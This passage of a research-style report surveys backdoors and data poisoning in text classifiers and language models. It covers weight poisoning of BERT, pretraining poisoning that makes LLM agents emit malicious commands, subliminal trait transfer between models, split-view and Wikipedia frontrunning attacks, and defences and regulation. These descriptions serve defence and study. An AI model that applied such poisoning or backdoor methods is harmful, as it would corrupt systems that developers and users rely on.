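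Mixing does not require the owner to know the trigger, but it does require enough trusted labels to restore the model's accuracy. With several hundred trusted labels, fine-tuning a fresh copy of the pretrained model might work nearly as well as mixing and would avoid the poisoned data completely. Mixing is therefore most useful when the owner has too few trusted examples to fine-tune a fresh copy.

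Another kind of repair starts with finding the trigger. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) applies unlearning to individual tokens, removing what the model has learned about them. This is better suited to a rare word with no other use than to a film title, since a model that unlearned "time" or "die" would also lose part of their ordinary meaning.

Checking a repair is as hard as choosing when to stop training, because the owner cannot measure attack success without knowing the trigger. An experiment is informative about this situation only if the people or program making the repair have no access to the trigger and someone else uses it to test the result.

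### How the methods compare

The table brings together typical results. They come from different datasets and attacks, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Method | Clean accuracy, without → with the method | What remained of the attack | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch instead of ten | 94.9% → 90.8% (SST-2) | 35% for a sentence, 62% for a style | Nobody can see when to stop |
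| Small bottleneck | 94.5% → 93.7% (SST-2, rare word) | 8% for a rare word, up to 100% for a sentence | Triggers that change much of the text |
| Gradient clipping | 88.2% → 84.8% (IMDB) | About 0% on IMDB, 95% on TREC | The right limit depends on the trigger |
| Voting on separate examples | Lower, since each model has little data | Guarantee for 0% to 12% of texts at a 1% poison rate | Large poison counts |
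| TextGuard with guarantee | 96.9% → 76.1% (HSOL) | Guarantee for 39% to 76% of texts against one word | Long triggers and wrong labels |
| Practical TextGuard | 91.8% → 89.3% (SST-2) | 1% to 44% | No guarantee |
| Mixing with pretrained weights | Depends on the trusted data | 27% in the toy model with half the change kept | Needs trusted labels |

The best independently repeated result is that moderate fitting suppresses rare-word triggers. The figures for TextGuard and differential privacy come from the researchers who proposed using those methods on text. In *CROWD*, Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024) seek guarantees with a different method, smoothed classifiers, which combine predictions made under many random changes. *A Survey on Backdoor Attack and Defense in Natural Language Processing* (2022) concluded that no defence worked against every attack on every task, and the later comparison by Pei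 and colleagues gives no reason to revise that conclusion.

High poison rates make data screens look more effective, but they are usually a harder test for a training method, because the model has more opportunities to learn the trigger. Moderate fitting and practical TextGuard might therefore do better against 50 poisoned examples in 67,000 than their published figures suggest. Of the measurements above, only Wallace and colleagues' tests of early stopping and Xu and colleagues' tests of differential privacy used poison rates below 1%.

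## Can a fault come from an upstream model?

The classifier can have a backdoor even if all 67,000 training reviews are genuine and correctly labelled, because nearly all of its 110 million weights come from a model that somebody else trained. The fault may be in the downloaded weights or in the text used for pretraining. A language model that writes labels or training texts can also pass on its own faults.

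### A backdoor in the downloaded weights

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) simulated an attack by training a backdoor into BERT-base, with five rare letter strings as triggers. They then fine-tuned the altered model on clean data, as a victim would, for three epochs at a learning rate of 0.00002. The table shows results for the method that worked best overall, when the attacker had the victim's training set.

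| Task | Attack success, original BERT | Attack success, altered BERT | Clean score, original → altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences (SST-2) | 4.2% | 100% | 92.9% → 92.3% (accuracy) |
| Toxic messages (OffensEval) | 7.3% | 100% | 80.2 → 79.3 (F1) |
| Spam (Enron) | 0.4% | 57.8% | 99.0 → 98.8 (F1) |

The attacker didn't need the victim's data for the first two tasks. The attack on SST-2 still succeeded every time with other review datasets, and the attack on OffensEval succeeded 97% to 100% of the time with other collections of messages. On spam, the substitute data lowered the clean F1 score to 68.8, which any user would notice. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam was harder because the emails contain such obvious signs of spam. The backdoor also worked with the names of five technology companies as triggers, with 100% success on SST-2.

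### Why clean fine-tuning leaves it in place

In the toy model of the decision boundary, clean reviews without the trigger don't change the trigger's weight, so a large weight in the downloaded model would survive fine-tuning almost intact. The same is true of BERT's token embeddings, because the loss has no gradient for the embedding of a token that never occurs in the training set. Fine-tuning does change the layers above, which all texts share, and it trains a new classification head. A backdoor in the weights therefore has to work through the summary vector. If the altered network gives a text with the trigger a vector like that of a positive review, the new head will learn from the clean reviews to label such vectors "positive".

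Larger changes to the shared layers can break this link. When Kurita and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.00005, still within the usual range, attack success on SST-2 fell from 100% to 65%. They suggest fine-tuning at a rate just below the point where training fails, but this reduces accuracy somewhat and doesn't always work. At the higher rate and a batch size of 8, original BERT's accuracy was 90.9%, two points lower than before, while the attack on toxic messages still succeeded 82% to 100% of the time.

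In *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, Li, Song and colleagues (2021) found that fine-tuning mostly changes the upper layers. They trained a backdoor into the lower layers as well, then fine-tuned at learning rates of 0.0001 for reviews and 0.00005 for spam. The table compares their attack's success with that of an earlier method by Kurita and colleagues, which didn't target the lower layers. In each case the attacker had the victim's dataset.

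| Fine-tuning data | Original BERT | Earlier method | Backdoor in lower layers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8.9% | 18.0% | 56.5% |
| IMDB | 8.6% | 24.5% | 44.0% |
| Enron spam | 0.4% | 20.4% | 48.4% |
| Lingspam | 0.7% | 85.2% | 81.2% |

After fine-tuning on SST-2, the lower layers still responded strongly to the trigger, and the effect faded only in the top few layers. The deeper backdoor also lowered clean accuracy by three points on SST-2 and five on IMDB. A user who fine-tuned a second copy of BERT from another source would probably notice a gap that large. On spam, the clean score fell by less than a point.

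A user can also scan the finished classifier for triggers. Kurita and colleagues tried every word in the vocabulary as a trigger and compared each word's success rate with its frequency. On film sentences and toxic messages, the real triggers stood out as rare words with very high success rates. On spam they were harder to pick out. Li and colleagues also tested triggers made of two words that have no effect separately, and this scan misses those.

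A checksum, a short code computed from a file, lets a user confirm that the download matches what the publisher released. It does not show how the publisher trained the model.

### Faults planted in the pretraining text

A reputable publisher may unknowingly release a faulty model, because much pretraining text comes from the open web. The experiments on this route use models that generate text, which developers usually train further on example conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. This further training is called post-training.

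*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) tested which planted behaviours survive post-training. The researchers pretrained models of five sizes, from 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Three of the four behaviours survived: writing gibberish after a trigger, repeating a private prompt after a trigger, and favouring a chosen product or false fact. The favouring behaviour needed no trigger, so it resembles an annotation artefact more than a backdoor. The fourth behaviour, answering harmful requests after a trigger, did not measurably survive.

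Gibberish was the most durable fault. It still clearly survived at a poison rate of 0.001%, or a million tokens, but not at a tenth of that rate. The researchers planned to release 105 saved models, covering seven poisoning settings, five sizes and three stages of training, which implies one run for each setting at each size.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more specific behaviour, which was to write a fixed malicious command when a trigger was present. One trigger was a rare string, and the other was a type of file path that could occur in an ordinary request. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on web text and turned them into agents that write computer commands. In the third stage of post-training, the models practised tasks that a program could check.

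The table shows results after all post-training, for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command.

| Poisoned documents | Trigger | Runs | Prompts with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | Both | 5 | 0.0% in every run |
| 2,500 | Both | 4 | 0.0%, 0.0%, 0.1%, 1.4% |
| 50,000 | Rare string | 3 | 0.6%, 0.8%, 20.8% |
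| About 500,000 (0.1%), 4B model | Rare string | 3 | 3.8% to 20.0%, mean 10.5% |
| About 500,000 (0.1%), 4B model | File path | 3 | 87.9% to 96.7%, mean 92.7% |

The first three rows mix model sizes, with one run per combination. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the attack still worked at a poison rate of 0.0005% (second row). At that rate, it succeeded on 1.4% of prompts, or 14 in 1,000, compared with none without the trigger, and only 0.07% of individual attempts produced the command. I consider this almost no effect. At the 0.1% rate, the backdoor was clearly present and became stronger with model size. With the file path as the trigger, the mean success rates were 13%, 52% and 93%, from the smallest model to the largest. However, the three runs of the middle model ranged from 24% to 84%.

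These results limit the claim that a fixed number of documents is enough, but they don't refute it. The 250 documents that made Souly and colleagues' models write gibberish contained about 420,000 tokens, which is between the 100,000 that had no clear lasting effect in Zhang and colleagues' experiment and the million that did. The 2,500 documents in Hu and colleagues' experiment contained about 500,000 tokens and had almost no effect. A specific command is harder to learn than gibberish, and the models had to retain it through more training. The number of documents needed may be nearly constant for each behaviour but differ a thousandfold between behaviours.

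Hu and colleagues' low-count runs can't show whether post-training removed the backdoor or the model never learned it. Before post-training, even the heavily poisoned models rarely responded to the rare string with the command, because they hadn't yet learned the conversation format. Neither study fine-tuned its models as text classifiers, so the risk that poisoned pretraining text poses to a classifier is only inferred from results on other tasks.

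### Labels written by another model

Many developers now use a large language model to label their training examples. The classifier, or student, then learns to predict the labels that model would give, including any mistakes that follow a pattern.

Suppose a language model labels 25,000 reviews, 250 of them sarcastic, and mislabels 60% of the sarcastic ones. A student classifier is then trained on those labels. If the student can recognise sarcasm but can't predict which sarcastic reviews are mislabelled, its loss is lowest when it gives the wrong label a probability of 0.6 on each of them. It then mislabels every sarcastic review. If the language model had mislabelled only 40% of them, the student would give the right label a probability of 0.6 and classify them all correctly. Whether a student is more or less accurate than its labeller on one kind of review can therefore depend on whether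 the labeller gets most of those reviews right.

The student always gives the wrong answer in the first case and the right answer in the second, but it agrees with the labeller 60% of the time in both. Testing on labels from the same language model would therefore hide the difference.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment with Hausa headlines shows how much damage a program's consistent mistakes can do, although their labeller was a set of rules, not a language model. The closest evidence for language models concerns preference labels, which record which of two answers is better. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) reports that a biased judge model passed a behavioural trait to a neutral student model through these labels, each carrying one bit. The main experiments used the judge's internal probabilities. Most labelling models write out their choice instead, and the paper describes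 its tests of judges that do this as preliminary.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The judge's bias is an example of subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues first described the effect in 2025. In their best-known experiment, they told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed every answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the lists, and the copy began to name that animal as its favourite. The number lists that made Clarke and colleagues' model answer in German worked the same way, except that they tied the trait to a name.

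The usual explanation depends on a shared starting point. Let the student have the original weights, and let the teacher's weights differ from them by a small change Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivative of each output with respect to each weight. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this step with Δ is

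η·|JΔ|²,

which is never negative. A small step therefore moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on any input for which their outputs differ, whether or not the input has anything to do with the trait. If the two models start from different weights, the student's J no longer describes how the teacher changed, and the argument fails.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this condition with small language models. They fine-tuned student models on numbers from teacher models biased toward a certain animal, and compared them with control students trained on numbers from unbiased models. The first four rows are for Pythia models with 160 million parameters.

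| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gains are increases in the probability of naming the animal. The effect can occur without a shared starting point, but it is then usually small.

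The effect is real but unreliable, at least when nobody is trying to strengthen it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B. With low-rank adapters (LoRA), the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% at the best rank, but it was only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) used in training. Tang and colleagues did get transfer with full fine-tuning in Pythia, so calling the effect a LoRA artifact is too strong. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), instructing the teacher to have a bias led to meaningful transfer in only one of four models.

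For classifiers, the main evidence comes from experiments with handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues gave a small network ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no meaning, and trained it only to classify the digits. A second network, the student, started with the same weights and learned to reproduce the three extra outputs. It didn't need images of digits for this, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes a version that uses random noise instead. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student still classified more than 50% of real test digits correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

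The dot-product argument covers only one small step. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, however, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the steps in this digit experiment tended weakly in the teacher's direction throughout training. A method called liminal training weakened this tendency but didn't stop the student from learning the digits.

That student started from the teacher's original weights and learned from exact numerical outputs, which carry far more information than a label. A text classifier usually does neither, as when GPT-4o labels reviews for BERT. The risk is greater when a developer has an open language model write or label the examples and then fine-tunes the same model as the classifier. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case. A teacher model that processes images and text had a visual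 preference and wrote numerical labels for an unrelated task. A student that started from the same original model acquired part of the preference.

### What checks on the labelled data miss

If the backdoor came with the downloaded weights, the labelled data contain no poisoned examples to find by reading a sample, counting words, filtering by internal vectors or estimating influence. Clipping doesn't help either, because no training example is pushing the model towards the planted answer.

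Even voting by models trained on separate examples can fail. If all 100 models start from the same altered copy of BERT, a text with the trigger may get 100 votes for the planted label. The certified guarantee still holds, because it covers only corrupted training examples. Methods that act on the incoming text still help somewhat. ONION can still delete an odd word, and TextGuard still passes a one-word trigger to only one of its models.

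An audit by models trained on a language model's labels will tend to confirm the language model's consistent mistakes. People who label a random sample independently can find the common mistakes. In the example above, a sample of 1,000 reviews would include about ten sarcastic ones, six of them mislabeled.

Independent labelling can't detect subliminal learning, because the labels may all be correct. A statistical comparison with data from an unbiased model might show a difference. When Tang and colleagues kept the frequencies of the teacher's numbers but discarded their order and context, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia, though only 5% to 36% in OLMo. But you can't tell from a shift in number frequencies that the student will prefer elephants, so somebody has to test the student for the trait.

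## What does it take to trust training data made by others?

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poisoned examples into the training set themselves. Real attackers have to get their examples into a training set that someone else controls, and how hard that is depends on where the labelled text comes from.

### Where labelled text comes from

| Source | Who could alter the text or the labels | How many examples one person could supply |
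|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators | Each annotator, and whoever manages them | An equal share, such as 1,350 if 50 people label 67,500 texts |
| Public dataset hubs | Whoever uploaded the file or controls the account | The whole dataset |
| Scraped web pages | Authors, site owners and anyone who later buys the web address | As many pages as they can write, edit or buy |
| User reports | Anyone with an account | The limit per account, times the number of accounts |

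An attack can succeed with a few dozen poisoned examples, far fewer than one annotator's share of 1,350. But someone who only labels texts can't choose which phrases they contain. Suppose a phrase occurs in one text in a thousand, or about 67 of the 67,500. If a program assigns the texts at random, each annotator sees one or two of the 67, and the other annotators label the rest correctly. In the toy model of the decision boundary, a phrase misleads the classifier only if its wrong labels outnumber its right ones by some margin, which one annotator can't achieve here.

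The risk is greater when annotators also write the texts, as the crowd workers did for SNLI, because they can use any phrase they like. It is also greater when a single company or language model labels everything.

Anyone with an account can upload a dataset to a public hub such as Hugging Face and later replace its files. A user who downloads a specific version gets the same files every time, but the uploader still chose everything in them.

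Scraped text often comes with a label from its author, such as the star rating on a review, so the author controls both the text and the label. With user reports, the two can come from different people, as when a spammer sends an email and the recipient marks it as spam or not spam. A spammer who also controls some of the receiving accounts can supply both.

### Three meanings of "trusted data"

A supplier who describes a dataset as trusted may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

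| Claim | What supports it | How it can fail when the other two hold |
|---|---|---|
| The file is unaltered | A matching checksum or digital signature | A faulty download loses part of the file |
| The labels are accurate | Independent people relabel a random sample | Well-meant rules mislabel half the headlines, as in the Hausa dataset |
| Nobody designed the data to mislead | Knowledge of who contributed each example | Somebody adds clean-label poison before publication |

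A checksum can only show that a file matches the one its publisher released. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, the secure kind of checksum, changes if a single letter of the file changes, and nobody knows a feasible way to make a different file with the same hash. But if the publisher's file already contained 50 poisoned reviews, the hash would still match. A digital signature adds evidence of who approved the file, but that person may not have known about the poison.

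Accurate labels don't rule out an attack either. A dataset with 50 wrong labels among 67,500 is still more than 99.9% accurate, and one with clean-label poison can be fully accurate. Evidence for the third claim therefore has to come from outside the data.

### Data that change after publication

Many large web datasets are lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, because storage costs, privacy and copyright make copies of the content hard to publish. Each user has to download the content again. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied what happens when the content changes after someone has compiled the list. They call an attack that exploits such changes split-view poisoning.

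A domain name expires when its owner stops paying for it, and anyone can then buy it. Carlini and colleagues examined ten lists of images and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each for no more than $60 a year. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned images, that is some 40,000 images. Newer lists have fewer expired domains, but on the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could still have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. This was possible because the list had taken almost a year to compile and some domains had already expired.

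People still download these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought six domains listed in each dataset, served no images from them, and counted over 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

They also tested whether this kind of control was enough to change a model. In a local copy of LAION-400M, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and left the captions alone. The images came from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. A model trained on this copy gave the targeted image the planted label 60% of the time. The experiment used images, but a text dataset published as addresses and labels would have the same weakness, since the text at an address could change while its label stayed the same.

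Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way, because people train models on copies of it that Wikipedia makes twice a month. Editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but the copying follows a published schedule and a predictable order, so a bad edit made just before a page is copied can end up in the copy even if an editor soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning. They estimated from past edits and reversions that an attacker could get changes into 6.5% of English articles. Their estimates for 35 other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

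Carlini and colleagues made no edits to Wikipedia, and they expect limits on editing and bans on suspicious addresses to keep a real attacker well below these figures. Wikipedia matters for text classifiers because it supplied over 75% of the words in BERT's pretraining text. An attacker whose edits ended up in that text would be poisoning the upstream model.

### What has changed since 2023

After Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers, six of the image datasets began publishing a SHA-256 hash for each image. The researchers also added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool, which had made about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Three large datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes when the researchers updated the paper.

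Publishing hashes is useless if nobody checks them. Two older face datasets had hashes, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset checked them.

Checking hashes also rejects usable data, because most changes to web content are harmless. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. The rest had changed, for instance through resizing. A user who discarded every mismatch would lose 62% of the images still available. Similarly, a page of text would fail the check after a corrected typing error or a new footer if the hash covered the whole page.

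For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues suggested copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back until trusted editors had reviewed recent changes. They estimated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness. But *AI Data Security*, a May 2025 guide by the NSA, CISA and the FBI with security agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, still described the copies as made at known times. Its account relies on the 2023 research, so it is only weak evidence that nothing had changed.

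### Documented cases

Spam filters have long faced such attacks because they learn from mail that anyone can send. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes tests from 2004 in which researchers added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Precision, the share of messages labelled spam that were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

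*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger experiment on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. The researchers added emails to the training data that each contained a whole dictionary and were correctly labelled as spam, so the filter learned to associate ordinary words with spam. With 101 of these emails in a training set of 10,000, it misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have been better off without it.

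The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the added emails were so long. At 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the other training mail together. BERT's 512-token limit would prevent a single email from affecting it through length alone.

Nelson and colleagues also tried to block a particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. They added 300 spam messages containing words that an attacker might guess would appear in the bid. When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words, the filter changed its answer on 60% of the 20 target emails. As a defence, they measured how each email affected the filter's accuracy and left out those that lowered it. This worked well against the dictionary emails, which do obvious damage, but it would probably miss a backdoor.

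Attackers have tried something similar on a working system. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) draws on his abuse prevention work at Google to describe how some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that Gmail's filter would learn from the reports. There were at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any worked, so the case shows that attackers have a motive and a route, but not how often they succeed.

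He also describes how users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews for CNN's app in 2017. A sentiment model later trained on app reviews, with the stars as labels, could have learned a false link between CNN and complaints, even though the users weren't trying to poison a classifier.

The evidence that Microsoft's chatbot Tay was poisoned is weak, although people often cite Tay as an example. Microsoft introduced Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and apologised for its offensive messages two days later (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). Microsoft's head of research blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (The Hacker News, 2016) reports that people produced some of the messages by asking Tay to repeat what they had written, which requires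 no training. Other messages were Tay's own, but Microsoft didn't disclose the exact flaw, so nobody outside the company can tell how much Tay had learned from its users.

None of these cases is a confirmed backdoor in a deployed text classifier. The 2025 and 2026 studies described earlier don't include one either, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used expired domains to poison two of the image datasets. In one, they found a single suspicious domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In the other, they checked a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious.

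The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful backdoor causes just a few wrong answers, which victims see among many ordinary errors. The Gmail attempts were easier to notice because they involved huge numbers of reports.

### How serious is the threat?

Carlini and colleagues call poisoning practical because an attacker can tamper with a web dataset cheaply and with little skill. *AI Data Security* also advises anyone who uses web-scale data to treat both split-view poisoning and frontrunning as viable threats.

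Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) argue in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often assume attackers have too much access. They surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, of whom 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data and 6.6% said the data were publicly accessible. To plant a backdoor and then use it, an attacker needs access to both the training data and the finished model's inputs, and only 4.7% let outsiders reach both.

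The survey also compares these conditions with published attacks. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 changed between 10% and 30% of the training data. The companies surveyed tended to get either none of their data or a large part of it from public sources, so a share between 10% and 30% was the least common.

This is a fair criticism of those papers, most of which dealt with images. It applies less to the attacks on text classifiers, which needed far smaller shares of the data. Grosse and colleagues give the example of a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the data, and note that most published attacks need more. On SST-2, 1% is 674 examples, more than thirteen times as many as Wallace and colleagues used.

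The finding on access is harder to dismiss, because someone who can't get a single review into a training set can't poison it, however few reviews the attack would take. But closed data may have come from public sources. Among respondents who kept their training data closed, 47.1% used no public sources, while 10% took more than three quarters of their data from them. Of all respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned models that somebody else had trained, so an attack could also come through the original model.

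The survey has limits. It took place in 2023, mostly among people in Europe and North America, and covered all kinds of AI. Respondents could report only the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues note that the real exposure may be higher.

The two positions apply to different developers. A company that trains on its own documents, labeled by its own staff, faces little risk from strangers. But a company that trains on reviews, user reports or scraped pages accepts examples from strangers by design, so the small number of poisoned examples needed for an attack is a serious concern.

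### Guidance and law

The agencies' guide treats data security as a matter of knowing where data come from and whether anyone has changed them. Its main recommendations for training data are:

- Keep a signed record of where the data came from and of every later change, in a form that allows additions but no silent edits.
- Check hashes when downloading data, and discard whatever doesn't match.
- Have each person who revises a dataset sign the revision.
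- Ask suppliers of datasets and pretrained models to certify that they know of no compromised data in them.
- Avoid web-crawled data if nobody has the resources to check it.

These steps are sensible, but most of them only help show that the file is unaltered. The supplier's certificate comes closest to addressing intent, but it covers only poisoning the supplier knows about.

Two other pieces of advice don't fit the evidence on backdoors. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. But Souly and colleagues found that clean data without the trigger barely changes the number of poisoned examples an attack needs. The defender doesn't know which trigger to include. The agencies also mention making slight variations of existing examples as one way to get more data, which would multiply any poison in those examples.

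They also suggest that a slow decline in performance is more likely to come from a natural change in the inputs, and an abrupt one from an attack. This distinction may help against a flood of false reports like the ones Gmail received, but a backdoor usually causes neither kind of decline.

CISA's 2025 alert *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* encourages defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guide, but doesn't oblige them to follow it.

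The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a more general report, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2), in March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks on AI systems, including data poisoning, and defines terms for them to give later standards and practice guides a common language. NIST describes the report as voluntary guidance, so developers aren't required to follow it.

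Article 15(5) of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that poison the training data or alter pretrained components. The article doesn't specify how many poisoned examples a system must withstand or how to test whether it does. Grosse and colleagues call the words "where appropriate" crucial, because different systems give outsiders different kinds of access.

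The duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval. The listed uses would normally include a classifier that filters job applications, but not an ordinary spam filter.

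### What a data user can do

A developer can start by recording who wrote each example's text, who chose its label, when the text and label arrived, and what changed afterwards. If one example looks suspicious, the developer can use the record to find everything else from the same person. The record also makes voting by separate models more useful. If each contributor's examples all go to the same model, a dishonest contributor can change only one vote, however many examples they supply. The guarantee that poisoning won't change the result then depends on the number of dishonest contributors instead of the number of poisoned examples. But the record doesn't show whether a contributor is honest, or whether ten accounts belong to one person.

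A cap on examples per contributor makes it harder for one person to supply enough poisoned examples. If an attack takes 50 and each account can supply ten, the attacker needs five accounts instead of one. The cap should be a fixed number rather than a percentage of the dataset, because a percentage lets each account supply more examples as the dataset grows, while the number needed for an attack hardly rises. Bursztein recommends limits per user and per internet address, but notes that criminals trade in both, so a cap raises an attacker's costs without stopping a determined one. A cap of ten is also impractical for paid annotators, since 67,500 labels would take 6,750 people. If annotators only label texts and don't write them, assigning the texts at random gives some of the same protection.

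Labels from a second, independent supplier can expose poison made by flipping labels. Suppose the first supplier's 67,500 labels include 50 flipped ones, plus honest errors and debatable cases at the rates Northcutt and colleagues found in IMDB. A careful second supplier would disagree on the 50 flipped labels, about 470 honest errors and some of the roughly 1,500 debatable texts. A reviewer could then find all the poison by reading up to about 2,000 texts instead of 67,500.

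Having two suppliers label the same data roughly doubles the cost of labelling, and it doesn't help against clean-label poison, because both suppliers give the same correct label. It also fails if the suppliers aren't independent, for example because they follow the same faulty instructions, hire the same crowd workers or use the same language model.

A test set should come from a different source than the training data and have labels from different people. It can then reveal artefacts and consistent labelling errors that a test set from the original supplier would share. Bursztein recommends testing every new version of a filter on a curated set that it must classify correctly before release, and comparing it with the old version on the same live traffic. The comparison could catch a campaign of false reports before the new filter makes any decisions. Neither check is likely to reveal a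 rare trigger that nobody has used yet, and the comparison will miss a fault that both versions share.

Finally, a developer should keep an exact copy of the training data, its hash, the training settings and the pretrained model. The text of 67,000 short reviews takes up only a few megabytes. If someone notices that a phrase always gets the wrong answer, the developer can search the copy for the phrase, find out who supplied the examples containing it, remove everything from that source and train again. If the fault remains, the developer can repeat the training with a pretrained model from a different source to check whether the fault came from the original one.

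A retained copy of the training data is useful only after someone has noticed the fault. Searching it for the trigger phrase won't find concealed examples like those of Wallace and colleagues, which share no words with the trigger, although the record of contributors may still connect them to other suspicious text. Privacy law may also require the developer to delete some of the data. The record should then at least note what is missing, so that nobody mistakes a later search that finds nothing for proof that the data were clean.
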